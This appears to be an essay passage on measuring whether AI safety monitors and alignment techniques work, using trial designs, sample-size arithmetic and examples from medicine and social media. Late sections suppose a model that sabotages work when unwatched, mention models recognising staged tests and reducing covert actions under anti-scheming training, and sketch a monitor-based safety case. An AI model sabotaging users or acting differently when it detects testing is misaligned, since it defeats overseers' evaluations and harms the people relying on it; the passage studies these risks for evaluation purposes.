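Anthropic's account of these safeguards gives test scores for Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. The account doesn't give the classifier's error rates or the number of people who sought help after seeing the banner.

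### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 994,900 | 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 flags (1.8%) are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only slightly, to 100 of 5,100, which is still under 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% instead would raise it to about 15%. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, and says its detection system must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

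The share of correct flags also depends on whether the monitor assesses users or individual conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the same error rates per user, about 21% of flagged users would be true cases. But a monitor that checks every conversation has many chances to make a mistake about each user. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% per conversation and errors are independent, a harmless user who has 20 conversations has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag.

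Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on the response to them. An unnecessary helpline banner briefly distracts a user, while a suspended account or a call to the police could do serious harm. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but the monitor will then miss more real cases.

Alerts to parents involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for such a history would reduce false alarms but miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two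 Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Scripted tests like these can reveal missed cases, but not how many alerts to real parents are false or whether an alert helps the teenager.

### Six designs

The table compares six ways of studying a monitor on live traffic. All but the silent run can estimate the effect of acting on the monitor's flags.

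| Design | What it identifies | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise users | Effect of monitoring some users while others go without | Low, because software can assign accounts | Blocked users return through accounts in the other arm |
| Randomise organisations | Effect of monitoring everyone in a company or school | High, because the trial needs many organisations | Organisations in different arms share practices |
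| Staged rollout in random order (stepped wedge) | Effect of introducing the monitor | Moderate, but takes months | Other changes during the rollout look like an effect |
| Alternating periods (switchback) | Short-term effect on the whole service | Low | Effects carry over into the next period, and offenders wait for the monitor to go off |
| Silent running (shadow deployment) | Number of flags and, after human review, the share that are correct | Low, apart from the review | Staff learn of dangers and do not act |
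| Comparison around a threshold (regression discontinuity) | Effect of acting on borderline cases | Low, because existing records may be enough | The result may not apply to clear-cut cases |

Randomising users works best when the monitor also runs silently in the control arm, as in the monitoring estimand set out earlier. Analysts can then compare only the accounts that received at least one flag, counting outcomes from the first flag onwards. This comparison is fair because the monitor has treated both arms identically up to that point. It also excludes the great majority of accounts, which the monitor never flagged. Selecting accounts by later flags would be unfair because a blocked user may already have left.

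Researchers must measure the outcome independently of the monitor. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes that, in practice, "safe" means whatever the deployed classifier doesn't flag. If researchers used that definition, a monitor that missed every case would appear to have eliminated harm. For the fraud monitor, blinded reviewers could read a random sample of conversations from both arms, including unflagged ones. Researchers could also use fraud reports from banks.

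In a stepped-wedge trial, every organisation eventually gets the monitor, in random order. Suppose 40 companies take part for five months, and ten of them start using the monitor at the beginning of each month from the second onwards. Suppose also that the monitor has no effect, but in month three the provider releases a safer model, which cuts harmful exchanges everywhere from 20 to 10 per 100,000. The average rate is 17 in the months when companies lack the monitor and 11 in the months when they have it, so comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the monitor reduced harmful exchanges by 35%. Comparing companies with and without it in the same month correctly shows no effect.

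OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually in August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute treated the launch as a natural experiment. It ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after, more than 4,000 in all. Any other change to ChatGPT between July and the second round of tests could have affected the results. If OpenAI had randomised the order in which accounts received the new features and disclosed that order, the testers could have compared accounts with and without the features in the same week.

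A switchback suits effects that appear and disappear quickly, such as the number of legitimate requests a monitor interrupts. It suits fraud poorly, because a person blocked on Monday can try again on Tuesday, when the monitor is off. The same fraud would then be counted as prevented on Monday and as a failure on Tuesday.

### What a silent run can find

According to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), the usual first step is shadow deployment, in which a new model runs beside the live system without affecting it. A "canary" release may follow, in which the new model handles a small share of the traffic and engineers increase that share if early results are good. A canary release is a randomised trial only if researchers assign traffic to the new model at random and compare the outcomes with those for the rest of the traffic.

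*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow run of a monitor for AI agents. One of the monitor's rules checked for repetitive text, a sign of fabricated content. On the first day, this rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources. The error would have recurred daily in live use, and the developers fixed it before the registered test period began. The monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

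This is useful evidence about false alarms, though 26 days without a flag are still compatible with an alarm on up to about 11% of days. It provides little evidence about sensitivity, because a monitor that had stopped working would also have produced no flags. The main evidence that this monitor could catch failures came from an offline test with six failures. Developers also need to repeat silent runs, because the results become outdated as users and their requests change.

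### Just above and just below the threshold

Many moderation systems give each item a score and act automatically when it passes a threshold. Comments that score just above the threshold should closely resemble those just below, so comparing outcomes between the two groups approximates a randomised trial. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design on 412 million Facebook comments from summer 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher threshold and warned their authors.

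The score did not completely determine the outcome, because users could report low-scoring comments and other systems could spare high-scoring ones. The researchers therefore calculated:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, if the share of comments deleted rose by 40 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fell by 0.05 per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.05 / 0.4, or 0.125 fewer violations. This estimate applies to comments whose deletion depended on which side of the threshold they fell.

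Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment led to 0.12 fewer violations per person over the next week (counted as later comments or posts that Facebook hid or deleted), from an average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. People whose comments were deleted also wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week. Over four weeks, the fall in violations persisted (0.19), but the fall in commenting had shrunk to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. People seemed to return to the platform and break fewer rules. Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

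These results are good evidence that acting on borderline content can change behaviour, although they count only the violations that Facebook's own moderation caught. The design compares deletion with hiding, rather than with no action, and may provide little evidence about blatant threats. A similar comparison of cases near an AI monitor's threshold would help a developer decide whether to raise or lower the threshold slightly. It would be much less useful for deciding whether to have a monitor at all, and for rare harms there may be too few cases near the threshold.

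### When blocked users come back

Most trials assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference. The Facebook study found interference between users. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting one comment reduced later violations by about 0.9 per thread, even when the researchers excluded everything that comment's author wrote. If a trial had assigned users in the same thread to different arms, the control users would have received part of the benefit.

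A trial of a fraud monitor has the opposite problem. Suppose each arm starts with 200 would-be fraudsters, and each of them gets working instructions unless stopped. The monitor stops half of those it sees. Of the 100 it stops, 60 open a new account, which the software assigns to an arm at random. Thirty go to the control arm and succeed. The other 30 go to the monitored arm, where 15 succeed and 15 give up.

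| What researchers count | Successes without the monitor | Successes with the monitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the trial | 230 | 115 | 50% |
| People, by the arm they started in | 200 | 145 | 27.5% |
| People, if the developer monitored every account | 200 | 130 | 35% |
| People, if the 60 went to an unmonitored rival instead | 200 | 160 | 20% |

A trial that counts accounts would give a figure of 50%, more than the monitor would achieve in any of the other cases. Researchers could keep returning users in their original arm by linking accounts through a payment card, telephone number or device. The trial would still give 35% rather than 20% if it did not count people who move to rival services, which is another reason to seek data from banks or the police.

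Randomising whole organisations keeps colleagues in the same arm, but organisations can still influence each other. A monitored bank may warn other banks about a scam its monitor found. If this helps the control banks too, the trial understates the monitor's benefit. Researchers can put organisations that work closely together in the same arm, ask organisations what they have shared, and keep the trial short. Grouping organisations this way leaves fewer units to randomise, which makes the trial less precise.

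### The comparator that changed during an election

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election show how a comparator can change during a live trial. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a reverse-chronological feed and left others with the default algorithm. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and Meta, which owns both platforms, could not censor the findings. In a companion experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political adverts from randomly chosen users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

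People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. Some readers concluded from this that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset, the researchers found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from 3 November. They concluded that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the 40.9% gap.

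The experiment ran for 91 days, 51 of them on or after 3 November. If the measures caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the algorithmic feed, a rough calculation suggests that they lowered that feed's average over the experiment by about 13%. Without them, the gap would have been about 32%, with the algorithm still showing less untrustworthy content. However, the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently. The 24% is also a before-and-after figure, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected it.

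Guess and colleagues' paper partly answers the objection. It acknowledges that another ranking system might have produced different results, and random assignment still supports their comparison with the feed that Facebook users received in those months. But the caveat did not mention that the system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research collaborations with Meta, argues that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Munger adds in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the experiments, because the platforms have since changed so much.

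Pre-registration did not prevent this problem because it bound the researchers but not the platform. In a trial of an AI monitor, the developer should give independent researchers a dated log of every change to the model, system prompt, filters and monitor in each arm. The researchers can then report results separately before and after a major change. If an emergency fix is needed during the trial, they can use the log to see how it affected the comparison.

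Outside researchers may not always need the developer's cooperation to test a monitor on live traffic. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that experiments on platform features generally require the platform's cooperation, which is rarely given. By contrast, a company that builds its own app on a commercial model can itself place a monitor between the model and the app's users and randomise its use.

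### OpenAI's safety summaries

A user may mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask a seemingly innocent question about medicines in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries" to connect the two. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later conversations. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond more carefully to this context.

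The company compared responses with and without these updates in internal tests designed to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Reported improvement in safe responses |
|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% |
| Several conversations, harm to others (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% |

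OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The figures also don't separate the effect of the summaries from the effect of the extra training.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages could conceal a few seriously wrong summaries, which might lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary user as dangerous. They also don't measure how often the system failed to write a summary when it should have. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without summaries. This is mildly reassuring about the summaries' effect on ordinary users, but it isn't evidence about their effect on people at risk.

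Randomising users would turn this into a trial. The system would write summaries for everyone who met its criteria, but ChatGPT would receive them in only one arm. Both arms would use the same trained model, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the summaries. Users would enter the analysis when the system wrote its first summary about them. Clinicians who didn't know which arm a user was in would judge samples of later conversations, and consenting users would answer questions about their safety and whether they had sought help. A switchback would work badly because a summary written in one period is meant to influence conversations in the next.

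Enough users would probably qualify. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or about 1,500 in every million, although the criteria for a summary may be narrower. Detecting a change in these users' safety, rather than in ChatGPT's replies, would require a far larger trial.

### Consent and withholding a safeguard

The design for safety summaries has an obvious ethical problem. In the control arm, the company would have a note saying that someone may be suicidal but withhold it from the model talking to that person. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise a similar objection to randomised trials of moderation. They argue that leaving some users unmoderated exposes other people to harmful content, and that malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation.

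All the women in the ovarian cancer trial gave written consent. Doctors could leave half of them unscreened because nobody knew whether screening saved lives, and the unscreened women turned out not to have missed a proven benefit. The same argument can justify a trial of a new monitor whose benefit is uncertain, but not switching off a safeguard that already has good evidence behind it. A trial should therefore normally keep existing protections in both arms and add the new monitor to one.

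If a trial requires consent, the people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Only 16% of the women invited to the screening trial joined. Consent is barely workable in a trial of fraud monitors, because telling users that some accounts lack a monitor would help fraudsters, and their victims would never have had a chance to agree. An ethics committee may allow a trial without individual consent if the added risk is minimal, but it would be hard to argue that withholding a safeguard against suicide adds only minimal risk.

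Random-order rollout partly answers the objection that a trial withholds protection. If a developer has the staff to introduce a monitor in only ten companies a month, some must wait, and choosing the order by lot is at least as fair as serving the largest customers first. The trial then withholds nothing that the companies could have had sooner. This defence fails if the developer could have protected everyone at once and delayed only to create a control group.

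Researchers can reduce the remaining risk by randomising only the uncertain cases. The monitor could act on every conversation that scores above a high threshold and on none that score below a low one, and conversations in between would be randomly assigned. In a trial of safety summaries, ChatGPT would always receive notes about an immediate threat to life, and the trial would measure the benefit of the other notes. An independent committee would watch the results and end the trial early if one arm did clearly worse.

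## Calculating the size of a trial, and the harms no trial can reach

The size of a trial depends mainly on how many bad outcomes it can expect to record. To test the running example's claim, a fall from 10 to 5 affirmed delusions per 100,000 conversations, each arm needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

conversations, where p₀ is the rate without the technique and p₁ the rate with it. As in the calculation for training runs, z₁ is 1.960 (5% false alarms) and z₂ is 0.842 (80% power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the claimed size). The first bracket squared is 7.85, and because both rates are tiny, the second is almost exactly p₀ + p₁, or 0.00015. Therefore

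n = 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 471,000

At that size, researchers would expect about 47 affirmed delusions in the usual arm and 24 in the constitutional arm, or 71 in total. Detecting a halving of any rare outcome takes about that many events, so a trial of an outcome a hundred times rarer would need a hundred times as many conversations.

Detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials. In an earlier table, the best existing method had an invented rate of 6 per 100,000. Showing that constitutional training improves on this, with a rate of 5 per 100,000, would take about 8.6 million conversations per arm, 18 times as many as the comparison with the usual post-training.

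The figure of 471,000 conversations per arm needs two corrections. The first is the design effect, which accounts for repeated conversations by the same user. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05 between them, it is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so each arm needs about 683,000 conversations from 68,300 users. The second is for cases the LLM judge misses. If it misses a fifth of real cases, the number rises by another quarter, to about 854,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, clinicians would need to read about 1,800 flagged conversations across both arms. A large developer could manage a trial of this size, which is similar in scale to Williams and colleagues' forecasting study at OpenAI.

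### Counting models instead of conversations

These calculations are enough for a claim about two particular models. A claim about constitutional training as a technique has to allow for differences between training runs, which makes each trained model a cluster, like a village in a trial of clean water. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in eastern Ethiopia, used a method that Hayes and Bennett published in 1999 for such cases. *Combining statistical and dynamical modelling to guide the design of cluster randomised trials for malaria* gives the version for proportions, which becomes the following if models vary equally in both arms:

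c = 1 + (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀)/m + p₁(1 − p₁)/m + k²(p₀² + p₁²)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

c is the number of models per arm and m is the number of conversations per model. The coefficient of variation, k, is the standard deviation of the models' true rates divided by their average. If k is 0.25 and the average rate is 10 per 100,000, most models trained the same way will have rates between 5 and 15 per 100,000.

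With 100,000 conversations per model, and all rates expressed per 100,000, the terms in the square brackets are 10, 5 and 0.0625 × (100 + 25) = 7.8. So

c = 1 + 7.85 × 22.8 / 25 ≈ 8.2

or nine models per arm after rounding up. Adding the correction for ten conversations per user makes it eleven.

More traffic shrinks only the first two terms, because m doesn't appear in the last one. With unlimited conversations, c is 1 + 7.85 × 7.8 / 25 ≈ 3.5, so the trial still needs four models per arm. Extra users make the measured rate for each model more precise, but they provide no information about the models that other seeds would have produced. If k is 0.25 and the average rate is 10 per 100,000, two models trained by the same method would differ by at least 5 per 100,000 about 16% of the time, however many people used them.

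The table gives the number of models per arm for other values, leaving out the correction for repeated conversations.

| Conversations per model | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 million | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The entries of 2 are too optimistic because the formula is unreliable with so few clusters. An exact test that reshuffles the models between arms cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10 with three models per arm. With four per arm, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so four is a sensible minimum unless the models are paired.

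The value of 0.25 for k comes from public health. *Effectiveness of a nutrition education package in improving feeding practices*, a trial plan from Tanzania, cites values of 0.15 to 0.25 in similar studies. *Differentiated prevention and care to reduce the risk of HIV acquisition* describes a trial in Zimbabwe that was limited to 22 clusters for practical reasons. Its planners had found a k of 0.17 in an earlier trial but, to be cautious, calculated power at 0.2 and 0.25. Language models may vary more or less than clinics, so a developer should measure k on its own models before choosing a trial's size.

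Eighteen separately trained models are a lot to test with users. Small add-ons like Lowet and Kurzeja's would make this easier, since many of them can share one base model, but the result would apply only to that base model. A developer that can train only two models should still run the trial and limit its claim to those two.

### Enrichment and composite endpoints

Harm to users is harder to count than model misbehaviour. An earlier calculation was based on the assumption that halving affirmed delusions would cut hospital admissions by 20%. If 20 in every 100,000 users would otherwise go into hospital during the 12 weeks, a trial would need about 1.8 million users per arm to detect a fall to 16, and all of them would have to agree to link their health records.

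Researchers can reduce this number by enrolling mainly people who are likely to have the outcome, which is called enrichment. CAST, for example, admitted only heart patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. Suppose half of all admissions come from the 2% of users whose messages before the trial suggested psychosis or mania. Their admission rate would be 500 per 100,000, and detecting a fall to 400 would take about 70,000 users per arm. To find enough of them, the developer would have to screen the earlier messages of 7 million users, but software can do most of that, whereas linking records and following people up is expensive.

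Enrichment narrows the result. If the technique prevents a fifth of admissions in this group and none elsewhere, the overall reduction is only 10%. The people at highest risk may also be the least willing to join. Enrichment is still worth using to study harm to users, because the trial may be impossible without it and high-risk users are the people the technique is supposed to protect. It doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed to support a claim about the technique.

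A composite endpoint counts a participant if any one of several outcomes occurs, such as a hospital admission, an emergency visit or a referral to a crisis team. If 200 users per 100,000 have at least one of these and the technique cuts that by 20%, the trial needs about 177,000 users per arm, a tenth as many as for admissions alone. But if the technique prevents only four admissions per 100,000 and leaves the other outcomes unchanged, the composite falls from 200 to 196. Detecting that would take about 19 million users per arm, because the more common, milder outcomes make up most of the composite.

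A composite therefore helps only when researchers have good reason to expect its parts to change in the same direction. Calls to a helpline don't belong in this one, because a safer model might increase them. Researchers should also report each part separately, in case a fall in emergency visits hides a rise in admissions.

### What zero events can show

Developers sometimes report that a model never misbehaved in testing. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* sets this chance equal to 5% to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

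π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero cases in 300,000 conversations therefore gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in medical literature to 1975 and reports that drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

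On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is still compatible with 1,000 cases of harm daily. The limit rises if the conversations aren't independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* calculated limits for children who had received several treatments each. Because no adverse events occurred, its researchers could not estimate how strongly one child's results were correlated, so they calculated the limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For 300,000 conversations from 30,000 users, the same approach gives limits of 1, 5.5 and 10 per 100,000.

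*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A judge that catches 80% of cases raises the limit by a quarter, and one that catches none will always report zero, however many occur.

The rule also assumes that future conversations resemble the tested ones. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) reports a deliberately absurd trial in which 23 people jumped from parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either arm died or suffered a major injury, because the average jump was 0.6 metres. Even 300,000 such jumps would not put an upper limit on the risk of jumping at cruising altitude.

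The same mistake is easier to make with a model, because its tests can look realistic and still leave out the situations that matter. Suppose a model would sabotage its user's work whenever it had access to something valuable and nobody was watching, and that one task in a million offers that opportunity. A test of 300,000 ordinary tasks has a 74% chance of including no such opportunity. The model would then pass, and the upper limit of 1 in 100,000 would be correct for that mix of tasks, but it would be no use for judging an agent that a company had just given control of its payments. Testers can stage the opportunity, but Souly and colleagues found that models recognised a simulation more easily when it offered a chance of sabotage, and adding more staged tests doesn't remove that bias.

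### Harms that cannot be endpoints, and models that retire early

Some harms are too severe ever to be the endpoint of a trial. Detecting a halving in the rate of harm takes about 71 events, and nobody could ethically allow even one catastrophe to compare two safeguards. A disaster large enough to affect everyone would also leave no control group. Researchers can run trials on earlier steps, such as whether a monitor stops planted attacks, but they will have to argue for the link between those steps and the catastrophe without trial evidence.

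A record without failures is weak evidence about such events. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded during its tenth launch. By the exact formula above, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch. The tenth launch was also in colder weather than any previous shuttle launch, so the earlier launches were an imperfect guide to it.

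Trials of ordinary harms are limited by time instead. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, examined 741 AI-related trials in an economics registry. The trials were planned to last 11.3 months on average, and AI companies released more than three generations of models in that time. Most of these trials test uses of AI, such as tutoring, rather than alignment techniques, but in both kinds of trial the tested model may no longer be available by the time researchers publish.

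A 12-week trial like the running example could finish within one model generation if the developer prepared it before release. For longer trials, CGD calls for designs whose results carry over from one model to the next, but says there is no best practice yet. One possibility is to repeat a small trial of the technique with each generation. If four generations gave rate ratios of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.50, a standard prediction interval for the fifth would run from about 0.37 to 0.67, and the developer could reasonably expect the technique to keep working. Ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 have a similar average, but the interval would run from about 0.1 to 2.7, so the technique could make things much worse. Even a narrow interval would be unreliable if the next model differed in kind from the previous four, for instance because it recognised tests that they did not.

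### The parachute argument

Critics have long objected that some treatments obviously work and don't need a trial. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should take part in one. A developer could similarly argue that nobody needs a trial to know that training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer.

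Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) accept the principle in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* and ask how large an effect has to be to make a trial unnecessary. One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in place for 720 ten-second periods. Counting half a removal over those periods, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of 1 / (0.5/720) = 1,440. The method also worked for 15 of 19 children in a published series.

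They suggest that confounding is very unlikely to explain a result if the rate ratio is above about 10 and the p-value is below 0.01. They say explicitly that this is a judgement and that ratios of around 2 don't qualify. Non-randomised studies of hormone replacement therapy and β-carotene found effects of about that size and badly misled doctors.

By this standard, some safeguards need no trial. If a model gives out the same password every time someone sends a certain message, and stops as soon as engineers add a filter, they can confirm the filter's effect by repeating the test on identical copies as often as they like. The running example claims a ratio of only 2. OpenAI's training against scheming reduced o3's covert actions by a factor of about 32 in artificial scenarios, but reduced deception by a factor of only 2.2 in more realistic conversations. A large ratio makes confounding an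 unlikely explanation, but the model may still have recognised the test, or the surrogate may not track harm.

Doctors also have a poor record of judging which treatments work so obviously that they need no trial. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 medical reversals, in which a trial contradicted an established practice that doctors were using with confidence. That is a large number, but it doesn't show what share of all practices would fail, because the review covers only three leading journals and depends partly on its reviewers' judgement.

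*A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a difficult case, dostarlimab, a cancer drug that made rectal tumours disappear in all of the first 12 patients. That is strong evidence that the drug shrinks tumours of this type, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and they don't show whether patients do as well in the long run as those who have standard treatment. *The Parachute Problem* discusses another difficult case, life support for newborn babies, where critics argued that doctors already knew enough and that a control group was indefensible. Developers who believe strongly in a safeguard will make the same argument, and the reply depends on how good the earlier evidence is.

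### Does randomisation do what its supporters claim?

Worrall (2002) raises a more philosophical objection in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*. Randomisation is supposed to balance every confounder, known and unknown, but researchers randomise once, not an infinite number of times, and any one division may be uneven. Worrall argues that because there are indefinitely many possible confounders, the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high. He adds that doctors accept aspirin for headaches and penicillin for pneumonia without any trial.

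Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, replies that a valid trial doesn't need balance. He compares a patient's outcome to the total of two dice, a red one for the patient's prognosis and a black one for the treatment. Before either die is rolled, the chance of a total of 10 is 1/12. If the red die has been rolled but nobody has seen it, 1/12 is still the right figure, even though the die can't have landed on its average of 3.5. If everyone can see the red die, the right figure becomes 0 for a score of 3 or less and 1/6 for a higher score. In a trial, researchers should likewise adjust for the important characteristics they have measured, and the confidence interval already allows for the rest. In *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, Senn also answers the point about indefinitely many confounders by arguing that only their combined effect on the outcome matters,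 and that this is a single quantity.

Senn has the better of this argument, but one of his practical points doesn't apply to AI. Worrall proposed matching the groups on everything known to matter and then tossing a coin, which he thought would do no harm and no further good. Senn objects that patients join a trial one by one over months, so nobody can match them in advance. But an AI developer can list all its base models before the trial, pair similar ones, and toss a coin within each pair. The coin toss still does some good, because it stops engineers from giving the more promising model to the technique they favour. Larroulet Philippi, in *There Is Cause to Randomize*, argues more generally that the case against exaggerated claims for randomisation doesn't show there is no reason to randomise.

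According to *Randomized controlled trials versus rough set analysis*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright defines an ideal trial as one in which all other causes of the outcome are equally distributed between the groups, and admits that nobody can tell how close a real trial comes to it. Senn's reply covers chance imbalances but not those that arise later, when people drop out or switch models, so trials need the safeguards described in earlier sections.

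In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright write that the effect of chance imbalances averages out to zero over many imaginary repetitions of a trial but can be large in any single one. They warn that significance tests become unreliable when the treatment affects a few people far more than everyone else.

This problem could affect the running example. Researchers expect 47 affirmed delusions in one arm and 24 in the constitutional arm. If one very heavy user in the constitutional arm accounts for 20 more, the totals become 47 and 44, and a real benefit almost disappears. Readers could detect this from the share of users with at least one affirmed delusion, which the trial also reports.

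Deaton and Cartwright also stress that a trial's result holds for the people in it, and that extending it to anyone else requires outside knowledge. They are right, and the invented companion apps, where constitutional training made no difference, illustrate the risk. But they oppose "only magical thinking" about trials, and they grant that trials need few assumptions, which helps to persuade a distrustful audience. That advantage matters a lot here because the developer that sells a model usually also tests it, and outsiders have little reason to accept its assumptions.

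### Waiting for evidence in AI policy

Demands for strong evidence can also delay action. Casper and colleagues collect examples from debates over AI regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should leave existing rules in place until they understand the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

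Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are harder to measure than others. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to postpone regulation, and they criticise the Bommasani article for not disclosing that five of its authors had industry ties. These points justify scrutinising who is asking for more evidence, but they don't show that a particular request is unreasonable. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who makes such requests as one group.

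Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process rules govern how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason, though not a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

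The argument is persuasive for cheap requirements such as registration. It is weaker for independent assessments, which may be expensive for a small developer, although Casper and colleagues note that the largest companies have already voluntarily promised many of these measures. The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues called for incident reporting and monitoring too, but didn't specify what regulators should do about them.

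This dispute is mostly about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts. Trial-grade evidence for an alignment technique instead shows whether a safeguard works, and in medicine the seller has to provide the equivalent evidence. A government can require strong evidence for a developer's safety claims without waiting for equally strong proof of danger. If nobody has shown that a safeguard works, that is a reason to be more cautious about the model that relies on it.

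### Safety cases, mechanisms and stress tests

Developers need another way to justify confidence about harms that no trial can measure. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each step of the argument has evidence attached, so critics can see which steps are weak.

In a simple case for an AI agent, the claim might be that successful sabotage will occur in fewer than one task in a million. The first step uses a record of 300,000 tasks without an attempt, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of attempts. The second uses tests in which a monitor caught 90% of planted attacks. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by the 10% the monitor missed gives 1 in a million.

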